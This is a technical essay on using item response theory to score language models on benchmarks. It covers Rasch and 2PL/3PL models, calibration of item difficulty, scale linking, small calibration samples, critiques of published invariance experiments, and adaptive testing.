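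Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) write in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that a correct answer to an easy item affects the ability estimate differently from a correct answer to a difficult one. This is true when an item is added to the test. If the model with 40 out of 50 on the easy form answers an additional item correctly, its ability estimate rises by 0.01 if the item's difficulty is −2 and by 0.11 if it is 2. If it answers incorrectly, the estimate falls by 0.12 for the easier item and 0.02 for the harder one. The statement is not true when we compare models that took the same test, because the right-hand side of the equation then includes the same item difficulties for all of them.

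When all models answer the same items, Rasch ability ranks them exactly as accuracy does, because every model has the same curve of predicted score against ability and that curve only rises. Even badly wrong difficulties don't change this ranking. However, the gaps in ability between models are not proportional to the gaps in accuracy. On the easy form, going from 25 to 30 correct answers raises ability by 0.45, while going from 40 to 45 raises it by 0.86, because the last few correct answers are harder to gain.

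The Rasch correction therefore matters for ranking only when models answer different items, and it matters more when those items differ widely in difficulty. In Kang's simulations, missing results and wide gaps in difficulty together distorted average scores more than their separate effects would suggest.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* also proves a converse, that among all models in which the chance of success rises with θ − b, whatever the shape of the curve, only the logistic one makes the total score sufficient. The chapter concludes that anyone who reports an average is assuming the Rasch model and ought to test it. That conclusion seems right if the average is meant to capture everything the answers reveal about ability, but too strong for an evaluator who only wants to estimate the full-benchmark score from random items, since the average does that without assuming a model.

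### What changes under 2PL and 3PL

The Rasch model gives every item's curve the same steepness, but Birnbaum doubted that real items are so uniform. In data from five examinations taken by 3,805 people, the correlations between single items and the total score varied at least five times as much as sampling error would explain. The 2PL model therefore gives each item a discrimination a, which sets the steepness of its curve. The 3PL model adds a guessing rate c, the chance that a very weak model answers correctly. For a question with four options, c might be about 0.25.

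| | Rasch | 2PL | 3PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))) | 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) | c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) |
| Weight of the item in the estimate | 1 | a | a / (1 + c × exp(−a(θ − b))) |
| Odds ratio of two models | exp(θ₁ − θ₂) on every item | exp(a(θ₁ − θ₂)), varying with a | Varies with a, b and c |
| Same ranking as accuracy on shared items | Always | Not always | Not always |

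In all three cases, the estimate makes the weighted sum of the predicted chances equal the weighted sum of the marks.

Under 2PL, θ multiplies the sum of a over the items answered correctly in the same derivation, so this weighted score replaces the total. Difficulty still doesn't affect the weights. Birnbaum gives a deliberately extreme example with four items, two with a discrimination of 100 and two with a discrimination of 1. A test taker who answers only one of the high-discrimination items correctly scores 100, while one who answers only the two low-discrimination items correctly scores 2, although the second has higher accuracy. A 2PL analysis can therefore rank models differently from accuracy even when every model answers every item.

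The information an item gives also changes, from p(1 − p) to a²p(1 − p). An item with a discrimination of 2 whose difficulty equals the model's ability gives as much information as four items of the same difficulty with a discrimination of 1.

On the Rasch scale, a difference of one logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.72 on every item. Under the more flexible 2PL, the multiplier varies by item, and Stanford AIMS Lab argues that the scale therefore has no unit of its own, only one that the analyst fixes by convention. A model with higher ability still has a better chance on every item, so the order of the models is preserved, which is usually enough for ranking them and predicting their scores.

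Guessing makes the weights depend on ability as well. With a = 1 and c = 0.25, an item has a weight of 0.97 when it is two logits easier than the model's ability, 0.8 when it is level and 0.35 when it is two logits harder, because a right answer to a question far beyond the model is probably a lucky guess. No score with fixed weights is a sufficient statistic any more, and two models with the same total on the same items can receive different ability estimates, with the higher estimate going to the model that succeeded on easier items. Guessing also reduces precision, so a four-option item level with the model's ability gives 40% less information than the same item without guessing. The item's difficulty is also no longer the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering correctly, since p at θ = b is 62.5%.

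### Perfect scores and zeros

If a model answers all 50 items correctly, its maximum-likelihood ability is infinite, because the predicted total in the Rasch equation approaches 50 as θ grows but never reaches it. If a model answers none correctly, the estimate is minus infinity. Perfect scores are common in AI evaluation because evaluators often test strong models on easy subsets.

The usual remedy is a prior, a distribution of abilities that the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the answers. Hofmann and colleagues score every new language model in this way, taking the ability that is most probable given both the prior and the answers. With a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation s, the Rasch equation becomes

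number of correct answers − sum of p = θ / s²

which has a finite solution for every score. If s is 1, a perfect score gives an ability of 2.27 on the easy form and 3.72 on the hard form, so the harder achievement still earns more.

But these estimates depend heavily on the prior. With s = 2, the ability estimate for a perfect score on the easy form is 3.31 instead of 2.27, even though the answers are the same. We can conclude from the data only that the model's ability is well above the items' difficulty, and we would need harder items to estimate it more precisely.

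The prior also pulls the estimates for ordinary scores towards its centre, more strongly where the items give less information. In the main example, with s = 1, the estimates fall from 0.53 to 0.47 on the easy form and from 0.55 to 0.50 on the hard one. Different sets of items therefore give slightly different ability estimates on average, although the difference shrinks as the number of items grows. The prior does not change the ranking of models that answer the same items.

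### The gain in precision

Knowing the difficulties also reduces the error in a score from randomly sampled items. If w is the mean of p(1 − p) over the bank, the within-item part of a plain average's variance is w / n.

Now suppose that the evaluator estimates θ from the n items and converts it into an expected score on the whole bank. A random draw contains about n × w of information, so the variance of θ is about 1 / (n × w). The expected score rises by w for each logit. The variance of the predicted score is therefore

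w² × 1 / (n × w) = w / n

and the between-item part has disappeared. (Under a correct 2PL model the variance is at most this, and usually a little lower, because sharper items get more weight.)

In the bank where p is 0.9 on half the items and 0.3 on the other half, w is 0.15. With 50 items, the standard error falls from 6.9 points to 5.5. A plain average would need 80 items to reach 5.5 points. If the target is the actual score on a 500-item benchmark, and the evaluator predicts only the 450 unanswered items, the error falls from 6.6 points to 5.2.

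In the earlier draw with 30 easy items, the model can expect 33 right answers, or 66%. At the model's true ability, the equation also predicts 33 right answers from this draw, so the easier selection does not inflate the ability estimate, and the conversion returns 60%.

The gain depends on how much difficulty varies across the items in the bank. There is no gain if every item has the same difficulty. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance falls by a third and the standard error by 18%, which is a useful but modest improvement.

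The gain from ability scoring is more useful when two models answer separate subsets. If the models have equal chances of success and each answers 50 items from the same bank, the difference between their plain averages has a standard error of 9.8 points. Ability scoring reduces this to 7.7 points, which is what plain averages give without any correction when both models answer the same items and their luck is independent.

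The difference is even larger with lopsided subsets. On the subset with 70% easy items, the expected plain average is 72%, but the converted ability stays at about 60%, with a standard error of 6.0 points. The standard error is smaller, 5.1 points, on a subset with 70% hard items, because the hard items in this bank are closer to the model's ability.

### The conditions

All of this assumes that the difficulties are correct, that one ability governs success on all the items, that answers are locally independent, and that the chosen curve has roughly the right shape. Whether benchmark data meet these conditions is an empirical question, but we can work out here what happens when they don't.

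Errors in item difficulties carry over directly into the ability estimate. If the recorded difficulties on the easy form are all half a logit too low, the model's estimated ability is 0.03 instead of 0.53, and its predicted score on the hard form is 30% instead of 40%. The standard error does not reflect this bias, and adding items with the same fault does not reduce it. Some checks also miss it. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), a study of uncertainty in neural-network IRT models, re-estimated abilities on random subsets of items and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from all items. The rank correlations ranged from about 0.86 to 0.99. As the study notes, agreement is comparatively easy here because both rankings used the same item parameters. An error in those parameters would therefore affect both rankings.

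The condition that a single ability describes each language model is harder to satisfy. Under both the Rasch and 2PL models, a language model with higher ability is more likely to answer any given item correctly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) objects that language models can differ in which items favour them. It extends the Rasch model by placing language models and items in a shared space, where the distance between them affects the chance of a correct answer.

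This happens with models C and D from the previous section, where C is better on easy items and D on hard ones. Suppose the difficulties were calibrated on models like C. If D is tested on a subset with 70% easy items, its estimated ability converts to a score of 57% on an even mix. If the subset has 70% hard items, the converted score is 66%. D's true score on an even mix is 62.5%. C comes out at 60% both times, so which model ranks higher still depends on the subset. The correction helps, because D's two converted scores are closer together than its raw averages, which would be 69.5% and 55.5%. But the ability estimates are still not invariant, and adding more items of the same kinds would not make them so.

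Failures of local independence mostly make the error bars inaccurate. Items can be dependent because they share a reading passage, as discussed earlier, or a prompt template, which Stanford AIMS Lab mentions. In an extreme case, if the easy form consisted of ten groups of five items and each group were answered all right or all wrong, the 50 items would carry only as much information as ten. The true standard error would then be 0.82, not the 0.37 calculated by assuming independence. Asking one question many times creates the same problem, because a model's peculiar strength or weakness on that question affects every answer. Takayama and Shimizu account for this by treating all responses to an item as one cluster when they compute the standard errors of abilities. They still assume that different items are independent, and they warn that related benchmark items can violate that assumption.

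## How question difficulties are estimated

Evaluators have to estimate a question's difficulty, measured in logits, from the answers of source models, which are the models used for calibration. They score the new models, called target models, afterward.

### Why the failure rate is not enough

If every source model has answered every item, ranking the items by failure rate gives the same order as ranking them by Rasch difficulty. The Rasch model treats models and items symmetrically, so the number of models that solved an item contains all the information in the answers about that item's difficulty.

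A question's failure rate is an unreliable measure of its difficulty when different models have answered different questions. On LiveCodeBench, only the newer models have answered the latest programming problems, and Stanford AIMS Lab points out that newer models tend to be more capable. The failure rates for those problems therefore come only from strong models, which makes the problems look easier than they are.

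In the earlier example of two items with equal failure rates, suppose that twenty models answer the same five items. Ten strong models also answer item X, and ten weak ones also answer item Y. Each strong model gets five of its six items right, each weak model gets one right, and half of each group solves its extra item. X and Y both have a failure rate of 50%, and only the results on the five shared items show that X is harder. Truong and colleagues describe difficulty as the expected share of test takers who fail, which only works if the same population of test takers answers every item.

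### Fitting the difficulties

If we knew the abilities, each difficulty would solve the mirror image of the equation for ability:

number of models that got the item right = sum of p over the models that answered it

But at the start we know neither the test takers' abilities nor the questions' difficulties. *Item Response Theory – A Statistical Framework for Educational and Psychological Measurement* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to estimate both. One treats every ability as an unknown number and fits all abilities and difficulties together. The other, marginal maximum likelihood, treats the test takers as random draws from a population and averages over the abilities they might have. Chen and colleagues lean towards the second for inference, though the two approaches converge when there are many test takers and many questions.

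Before estimating difficulties, the analyst must fix the scale. The Rasch model leaves only the zero point arbitrary, while 2PL also leaves the unit arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination doesn't change any predictions. A common choice is to give the source models' abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This doesn't restrict 2PL, but the Rasch model's common slope already sets the unit, so there a standard deviation of 1 is an assumption about how much the source models differ in ability. Sun and colleagues estimated that spread from the data instead and obtained very similar difficulties.

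The marginal approach usually uses the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. For simplicity, suppose that ability can only be −1 or 1, with equal probability, and that all difficulties start at 0. A model with five of six items right is then e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to have ability 1 as −1. The expectation step therefore gives it a weight of 98% at ability 1 and 2% at −1, and reverses these weights for a model with one of six right. The maximization step then sets each item's difficulty so that the expected number of right answers, under these weights, equals the actual number. This moves item X to 0.97 and item Y to −0.97. The new difficulties change the weights slightly, and after a few more rounds the two items settle at 0.98 and −0.98, almost two logits apart despite their equal failure rates. Real programs do the same with a finer grid of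 abilities, weighted by a normal curve.

The averaging over ability has to take all of a model's answers together, because its other answers show whether it is strong. The formulas in Truong and colleagues' paper average over ability separately for each answer. Taken literally, they would make a question's difficulty depend only on its success rate, so X and Y would have equal difficulty. The formulas are probably shorthand, because Truong and colleagues cite the standard algorithm.

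Sun and colleagues used Bayesian sampling instead. They gave every ability and difficulty a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then drew thousands of complete sets of values, with more plausible sets drawn more often. The average of an item's draws is its estimated difficulty, and their spread is the uncertainty. The method is slower than EM but gives finite values even for items that every model solved or every model failed.

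Before fitting the statistical model, Sun and colleagues counted how often a weaker language model beat a stronger one on an item, and how often a language model did better on a harder item than on an easier one. They accepted a benchmark if neither rate exceeded 30%. The rates were 5% and 6% for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and both were 26% for MedQA, a set of medical questions. After fitting, they checked that four separate runs of the sampler agreed, and all 25 benchmarks passed. This agreement shows that the computation worked, but the runs can also agree when the statistical model is a poor fit for the data.

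### Adding items to an existing scale

Benchmarks need new questions as old ones leak. Re-estimating every ability and difficulty each time would shift the scale, so evaluators can hold the source models' abilities fixed and estimate only the new question's difficulty. Suppose five models with abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 try a new question, and three of them solve it. The expected number of correct answers is 2.5 at a difficulty of 0 and 3.0 at a difficulty of −0.59. Since three models solved the question, its estimated difficulty is −0.59.

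Sun and colleagues did this for questions that a language model had rewritten to fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty. The source models answered each new question as many times as they had answered the originals, and their ability estimates were held fixed at the earlier values. The procedure works only while the same versions of those models remain available. Companies retire and update models, so evaluators who rely on hosted models may lose access to their source models.

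When two tests already have separate scales, evaluators can link them through shared items or shared models. Suppose twenty models took both tests, and their average ability is 0.3 on the first scale and −0.5 on the second. Under the Rasch model, adding 0.8 to every ability and difficulty on the second scale aligns the two scales. (A 2PL link must also stretch or shrink one scale.) If each ability estimate has a standard error of 0.4, the shift of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.13. That error affects every item on the second test equally, so adding unshared items does not reduce it.

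Truong and colleagues used shared models to place machine-written questions on the same scale as the originals from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. They had 35 language models answer the original questions and two generated sets, then calibrated all three sets jointly on 27 of the models. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) used shared questions instead. One group of students took AI-written exams and another took exams made of standardized test questions, and both groups' answers to a shared pre-test put the exams on one scale. This analysis assumed that each student's ability stayed constant between the pre-test and the exam. If one group had learned more in that time, its exam would have looked easier than it was. Language models with fixed weights avoid this problem because they do not learn between tests.

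A model's results can change with how evaluators run the test. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two leaderboards that had 22 models in common. One leaderboard recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right. The same models tended to get higher ability estimates from the second. Counting the most probable option as the model's answer closed much of the gap, but differences remained, and their size and even direction varied by model and subject. An analyst who had used these models to link two different tests would have mistaken part of this shift for a difference in difficulty between the tests.

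When two tests have no items or models in common, the software still produces estimates, but the two sets are not on the same scale. Suppose one group of models averages two logits above another, and each group takes a different one of these tests. If an analyst sets the average ability in each group to 0, a weak-group model at 0.5 appears to beat a strong-group model at 0, although it is really 1.5 logits behind. The predictions fit the data as well as they would on the correct scale, so no check of fit can reveal the mistake.

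A milder form of the problem arises within MMLU. Takayama and Shimizu calibrated each of its 57 subjects separately, setting the average ability of the reference models to 0 in every subject. They warn that abilities are not comparable across subjects. A model with an ability of 1.0 in both politics and algebra is equally far above the reference average in each, but it may still be much better at politics than at algebra.

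More generally, the zero point depends on the population of models used for calibration. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes this dependence as a drawback of IRT and proposes scales that do not refer to a population. Linking keeps later results on the scale that the first population defined, but does not remove the dependence.

### Too few models

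AI benchmarks have many questions and few models to answer them, whereas school tests have few questions and many test takers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* calibrates more than 5,000 questions on 192 models, Truong and colleagues had 172 models for 217,268 questions, and Sun and colleagues used 12 models for most of their benchmarks. Extra questions help to estimate the source models' abilities more precisely, but a question's difficulty can be estimated only from the models that answered it.

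The standard error of a difficulty has the same formula as that of an ability, 1 / √(sum of p(1 − p)), except that the sum is over models instead of questions. In the example with five models, the standard error is 1.1 logits, so the estimate of −0.59 is very imprecise. The table gives typical standard errors, assuming that the source models' abilities are known and follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1, and that each model answers once.

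| Source models | Standard error, item of difficulty 0 | Standard error, item of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 48 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 172 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Difficulty estimates are worse for hard items because few source models have abilities near those items' difficulty. With 12 models, about one in eight items at difficulty 2 would get no right answers, and maximum likelihood would estimate their difficulty as infinite. Truong and colleagues removed items on which all models scored the same and items with fewer than 30 test takers.

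Takayama and Shimizu found the same pattern in simulations, where they fitted a 2PL model to 100 items and varied the number of respondents from 25 to 1,000. The error in the item parameters was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents, so halving the error took four times as many respondents.

Sun and colleagues had each of their 12 models answer most questions at least four times, and up to 32 times on the smallest mathematics sets. But, as Takayama and Shimizu note, repeated answers don't add respondents, and any unusual weakness that one of the 12 models has on a question still affects that question's estimated difficulty.

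Many models are also closely related, having been fine-tuned from the same base model or trained on similar data. The combined MMLU data had 6,544 entries, but Takayama and Shimizu caution that these are not 6,544 independently developed models. When they plotted ability against average score in one subject, models derived from Mistral's formed a separate band. In the extreme case, 100 models in ten families, with identical answers within each family, would provide only as much information as ten models. The true standard error for an item of difficulty 0 would be 0.70, but a calculation that assumed independence would give 0.22.

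Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether the standard software can handle benchmark data in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They simulated response matrices based on six benchmarks under 18,000 conditions and compared four estimation methods. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled could give unreliable estimates of item properties and unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Benchmark data often have both features, because leaderboards collect clusters of similar models.

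Sun and colleagues defend their choice of 12 models, which range from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, with a leave-one-out check. They refitted the difficulties 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. Across 21 benchmarks, the correlation between the refitted difficulties and those from the full fit averaged 0.993. The lowest average for any benchmark was 0.972, and the lowest correlation for any single refit was 0.914.

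These correlations are high partly because each refit shares 11 of its 12 models with the full fit. Even with random numbers, the average of 12 columns correlates at 0.96 with the average of 11 of them. If we treat the models as interchangeable, we would expect difficulties estimated from two separate sets of 12 models to correlate at roughly 0.84 when the refit correlation is 0.993, and at only about 0.36 when it is 0.972. This calculation is crude because the models differ greatly in ability. The refits do show that no single model drives the results. Calibrating on two halves of a larger set of models would be a stricter test of whether 12 are enough.

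### Using answer probabilities

Some language models expose the probability they assign to each option of a multiple-choice question. A model that gives the correct option 55% and one that gives it 99% both get a mark of 1, so calibration on marks ignores the difference. Takayama and Shimizu therefore fit a 2PL model to both marks and probabilities, entering the correct option's probability as a fractional mark between 0 and 1.

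In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, probabilities calibrated items more precisely than marks did. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with marks reduced the error slightly more than adding 100 more models with marks. But when they started from 100 models with probabilities and added models with marks, the error rose at first, because the method gave the noisier marks the same weight as the probabilities. Weighting each answer by its precision might avoid this, and they suggest it as future work.

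The size of the gain depends on the assumptions used to generate the data, which were that the probability of the correct option varies less than a right-or-wrong mark and has the same expected value. The first assumption is mild, but the second fails on the MMLU data, where the average probability of the correct option was systematically lower than accuracy. Models that reason at length before answering may not provide a usable probability, so the method is hardest to apply to many of the models evaluators now care about most.

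### How errors in difficulty reach the ability estimate

Errors in the item difficulties shift a target model's ability estimate by their average, weighted by each item's share of the test's information. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel. With 48 source models and 50 items of middling difficulty, each recorded difficulty is off by about 0.32, which shifts the ability estimate by about 0.04, while luck in the target model's answers adds an error of about 0.31. As a rule of thumb, with N source models of similar ability to the target, the variance from difficulty errors is 1/N of the variance from luck. Even with only 12 source models, difficulty errors would raise the standard error of the ability estimate by only 4%.

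But the same difficulty errors affect every target model that takes those items. If 100 new models take the 50 items, the random error in their average estimated ability falls to 0.03, while the error from the difficulties stays at 0.04. Testing more target models would not reduce this error, because it comes from the source models' answers. It mostly cancels when two target models of similar ability answer the same items, but not when they answer different items, which is when the correction is most useful.

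Errors that questions share do not cancel out. If two of 12 source models had trained on leaked answers to a group of questions, the whole group would look too easy. Difficulties can also shift for all target models together if those models are much stronger than the source models.

Choosing items by their estimated difficulty creates another shared error. Suppose that true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 and are estimated from the results of 12 source models with a standard error of 0.64. The items with an estimated difficulty of 2 include many whose difficulty was overestimated by chance, and their true average is about 1.4. A target model tested on them would get an ability estimate about 0.6 too high. A suitable prior on the difficulties, like the one Sun and colleagues used, pulls extreme estimates toward the average and removes most of this bias.

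Published error bars often exclude calibration error, the uncertainty in the estimated item parameters. For the 22 models on both leaderboards, Takayama and Shimizu report standard errors that treat these parameters as exact, and they state that calibration error is excluded.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

Calibrating a new question requires answers from many models. Truong and colleagues tried to avoid this by predicting difficulty from the question itself, which they call amortized calibration. They fed each question to the language model Llama-3-8B and took its embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. A linear model then turned the embedding into a difficulty. They fitted its weights the way difficulties are ordinarily fitted, by choosing the values that made the observed answers most probable.

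Each of 22 datasets had its own predictor, and a global predictor covered all of them, using a short description of the dataset added to each question. A linear model with 4,096 weights can reproduce the difficulties of a small dataset exactly, so only its results on held-out data count as evidence. On that data, amortized and ordinary calibration gave closely matching results in predicting answers and estimating ability. Embeddings from a different language model led to the same conclusion.

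Truong and colleagues then trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. Its questions missed the requested difficulty by an average of only 0.15, but the same predictor both assigned those difficulties and determined the model's reward during training. The AIR-Bench experiment is better evidence because real models answered the questions. For eight models kept out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with abilities estimated from the original ones, though this figure is imprecise because there were so few models.

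The main comparison of the two kinds of calibration covers datasets that were used in the fitting, although the global predictor is meant to extend to new ones. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tested the harder case of new datasets. They used 11 of the same datasets, with between 436 and 29,407 questions each. They described each question by several numbers instead of a single difficulty, and each model by several abilities. A model's chance of answering correctly depends on how well its abilities match the question's numbers. They estimated both sets of numbers from the answers, then trained a neural network to predict a question's numbers from its embedding.

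In each round, Shang and colleagues trained on 80% of a dataset's questions and predicted whether models would correctly answer the remaining 20%, or questions from another dataset. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. They computed AUC across models on a single question to test whether the method ranks models correctly, and across questions for a single model to test whether it identifies which questions are hard.

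Within a dataset, both kinds of AUC were high. On a new dataset, the AUC for ranking models held up to some extent, depending on the pair of datasets, but the AUC for ranking questions, the task that calibration requires, fell much closer to 0.5. The reported values also overstate typical performance, because Shang and colleagues give the 90th percentile of AUC, which nine models in ten did not exceed.

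Evaluators can therefore use the text of new questions to estimate their difficulties provisionally when the questions are of a familiar kind, such as another batch of school mathematics problems. For a benchmark in a new field, they still need models to answer many of the questions before they can trust the scale.

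## Experiments that score one model on different sets of questions

Invariance is the claim that easy and hard questions give the same ability estimate. Psychometricians tested it on people decades before anyone tested it on language models.

### Law students on an easy test and a hard test

In 1967, the American psychometrician Benjamin Wright presented a conference paper, *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, on the answers of 976 beginning law students to 48 reading questions from the Law School Admission Test. Wright used the Rasch model to calibrate all 48 questions together, then split them into a test of the 24 easiest and a test of the 24 hardest. Each student thus had a score and an ability estimate from each test.

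| | Easy half | Hard half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number right, out of 24 | 17.16 | 10.38 | 6.78 |
| Average ability, in logits | 0.464 | 0.403 | 0.061 |
| Standard deviation of ability | 0.997 | 0.868 | 0.749 |

The same students averaged 72% on one half and 43% on the other, but their average ability estimates differed by only 0.06 logits. But a single student's two estimates typically differed by about three quarters of a logit, because 24 questions measure ability only roughly. Wright divided each student's difference by the standard error expected from luck alone. If luck were the only cause, these standardized differences would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The actual values were 0.003 and 1.014.

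The standard deviation is the more informative of the two figures. Wright estimated the difficulties from the answers of these same students, and a Rasch calibration chooses difficulties that make the predicted number of right answers to each question match the actual number. The averages from the two halves were therefore almost certain to agree. The standard deviation could have been well above 1, for instance if some students were relatively strong on easy passages and others on hard ones. Its standard error was 0.023, so real differences of that kind could still be as large as roughly a quarter of a logit.

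Rasch scoring barely changed the correlation between the two halves, because it ranks people who answer the same questions in the same order as their raw scores do. Wright's figures imply a correlation of about 0.68 for raw scores and 0.69 for abilities.

Wright also calibrated the test twice, once on the 325 students with the lowest scores (23 or less) and once on the 303 with the highest (33 or more). The two curves for converting a score into an ability were almost identical. This result is weaker than it looks, because the curve depends on the set of difficulties in the test and not on which question has which difficulty. Two calibrations could assign different difficulties to individual questions and still produce the same curve.

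The questions had not been written to suit the Rasch model. Each had five options, so guessing was possible. They also differed considerably in discrimination, and several shared a passage. Wright took the good result as a sign that the model tolerates such departures. A decade later, Tinsley and Dawis (1977) gave college and high school students pairs of tests made up of word, picture, symbol or number analogies. Raw scores depended on item difficulty, while Rasch ability estimates were relatively independent of it. But studies that used the Rasch model to put school tests of different levels on one scale reached conflicting conclusions about whether it was adequate, so not every test can be expected to show the invariance that Wright found.

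### Predicting 50 answers from 50 others

Truong and colleagues ran two experiments like this on language models. The published version of their paper covers 183 models and 78,712 questions. It uses the same 22 datasets as their preprint, but slightly more models and far fewer questions.

In one experiment, Truong and colleagues picked a model at random and drew two separate random sets of 50 questions from a calibrated bank. They scored the model on one set, by both its plain average and its Rasch ability, and used each score to predict which questions in the other set the model would get right. They repeated this with ten models and ten pairs of sets for each. They again measured success by AUC, the chance that a right answer had received a higher prediction than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC was 0.78 ± 0.07 for Rasch scoring and 0.50 ± 0.07 for the plain average. They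 conclude that the average is highly sensitive to the subset drawn, while the Rasch score generalizes.

That conclusion does not follow, because the average gives every question in the second set the same prediction, which guarantees an AUC of 0.5. If the model gets 30 of the 50 questions right, there are 600 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and all 600 are ties. The AUC would be 0.5 whatever the average was, even if it were perfectly stable and equal to the model's full-benchmark score.

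The Rasch result is equally weak evidence that the ability estimate is stable. The predicted chance of success depends on θ − b, the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, so the predictions for any one model rank the questions from easiest to hardest. Changing θ raises or lowers all the predictions but keeps their order, and AUC depends only on that order. An evaluator who replaced the estimated ability with an arbitrary number would therefore get the same AUC for that model. In the earlier bank, where a model gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, knowing which questions are easy is enough to reach an AUC of 0.81.

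The 0.78 shows that difficulties calibrated on other models help predict which questions a given model will fail. The correction would be useless if they didn't. A separate comparison by Truong and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they hid a fifth of the answers in the response matrix and predicted them, much of the predictive power came from question difficulty and comparatively little from the models' abilities.

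These arguments apply to an AUC computed for one model at a time, and Truong and colleagues do not explain how they combined the answers. The plain average's spread of 0.07 is puzzling, because computing the AUC separately for each model would have given exactly 0.5 every time. Some AUCs must therefore have combined answers with different predictions. But if they had combined models of very different ability, the average should have scored above 0.5. For example, if one model gets 90% right, another gets 30% right, and each contributes the same number of answers, the plain average has a pooled AUC of 0.81 because it separates the strong model from the weak one.

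A fairer comparison would have each method predict the share of right answers in the second set. In the example bank, the typical errors would be 9.8 points for the plain average and 7.7 for a Rasch prediction, the same as for two equal models on separate subsets. The Rasch prediction's advantage is real but far smaller than one would expect from the gap between 0.78 and 0.50. Random sets from one bank are also unlike the two hospitals that Truong and colleagues mention when they discuss this result, because the hospitals' questions differ systematically in difficulty.

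### Scoring a model on easy subsets and on hard ones

In their other experiment, Truong and colleagues tested the score itself under conditions where averages should fail. For each dataset, they drew 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each. They left one target model out of the calibration, which removes the circularity in Wright's design. They then estimated the target's Rasch ability on every subset and computed its plain average, which they converted to log odds so that both scores were in logits. They did the same on the full dataset for comparison.

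They plot the results for three datasets: a commonsense test, the text-classification test RAFT and the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. The plain averages form two separate clusters, one from the easy subsets and one from the hard ones. Neither cluster includes the full-data value, but the Rasch estimates do cover it. The theory predicts these clusters. In the earlier example, a model that got 80% on an easy form and 40% on a hard one had practically the same ability on both, even though the log odds of its scores were 1.4 and −0.4.

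Truong and colleagues count a method as reliable on a dataset if the spread of its estimates includes the full-data value, which is a lenient standard. A method whose estimates ranged over six logits would pass, and a biased method might too. Suppose ability estimates averaged 0.4 logits too high on the easy subsets and 0.4 too low on the hard ones, with a standard error of 0.25. Two or three of the 50 easy subsets would still give an estimate below the true value, so the spread would include it. But two equally good models, one tested on easy questions and the other on hard ones, would appear 0.8 logits apart, which is the difference between a 50% and a 69% chance of answering a question correctly.

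The plain average failed even this easy test, which is strong evidence against using it when subsets differ in difficulty. IRT passed, but this is weaker evidence in its favour. Wright's analysis was stricter, because it compared the easy and hard estimates directly and measured the differences against their expected error. The hundred subsets also overlap, so they provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones would. The commonsense dataset has 498 questions, and if the hard subsets came from its harder half, any two of them would share about 40 of their 100 questions. The experiment also used only one target model per dataset, so it cannot show how often a model is unusually good at hard questions relative to easy ones, in which case its ability estimate would change with the subset's difficulty.

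### Adaptive testing

An evaluator can also give each model different questions on purpose. In computerized adaptive testing, the program re-estimates the test taker's ability after each answer and uses the estimate to choose the next question. Wright wrote in 1967 that measurement error is smallest when the test taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly, so the best question is one whose difficulty matches the test taker's ability.

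A question at the model's own level provides information p(1 − p) of 0.25. This falls to 0.20 for a question that is one logit too easy or too hard, 0.10 at two logits, and less than 0.05 at three. Five questions that are three logits too easy or too hard therefore provide less information in total than one question at the model's level.

Suppose, for example, that the evaluator starts with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the bank has a question at every difficulty.

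| Question | Difficulty | Answer | New ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Right | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | Right | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.74 | Wrong | 0.45 |

The fourth question would have a difficulty of 0.45. The equation for ability is the same as for a fixed test, because each choice of question depends only on answers already in the equation. The evaluator stops after a set number of questions or when the standard error is small enough. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, draws the first question at random and can stop based on the standard error.

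When questions are chosen adaptively from a large bank, every model ends up answering about half of its questions correctly. A model with an ability of −1 and one with an ability of 2 would both score near 50%, the first on easy questions and the second on hard ones. The raw averages are almost useless for telling which model is better, so the comparison depends entirely on the calibrated difficulties. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that adaptively chosen items may no longer represent the full benchmark, so the scores need a suitable correction.

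Choosing questions near the model's level reduces the number needed, and the reduction is larger when random questions match that level poorly. In the example bank, 50 random questions give a total information of 7.5. The hard questions are closer to the model's level, so 36 of them give the same total. If every question were exactly at the model's level, 30 would be enough, which is 40% fewer than the random sample and the minimum possible under the Rasch model.

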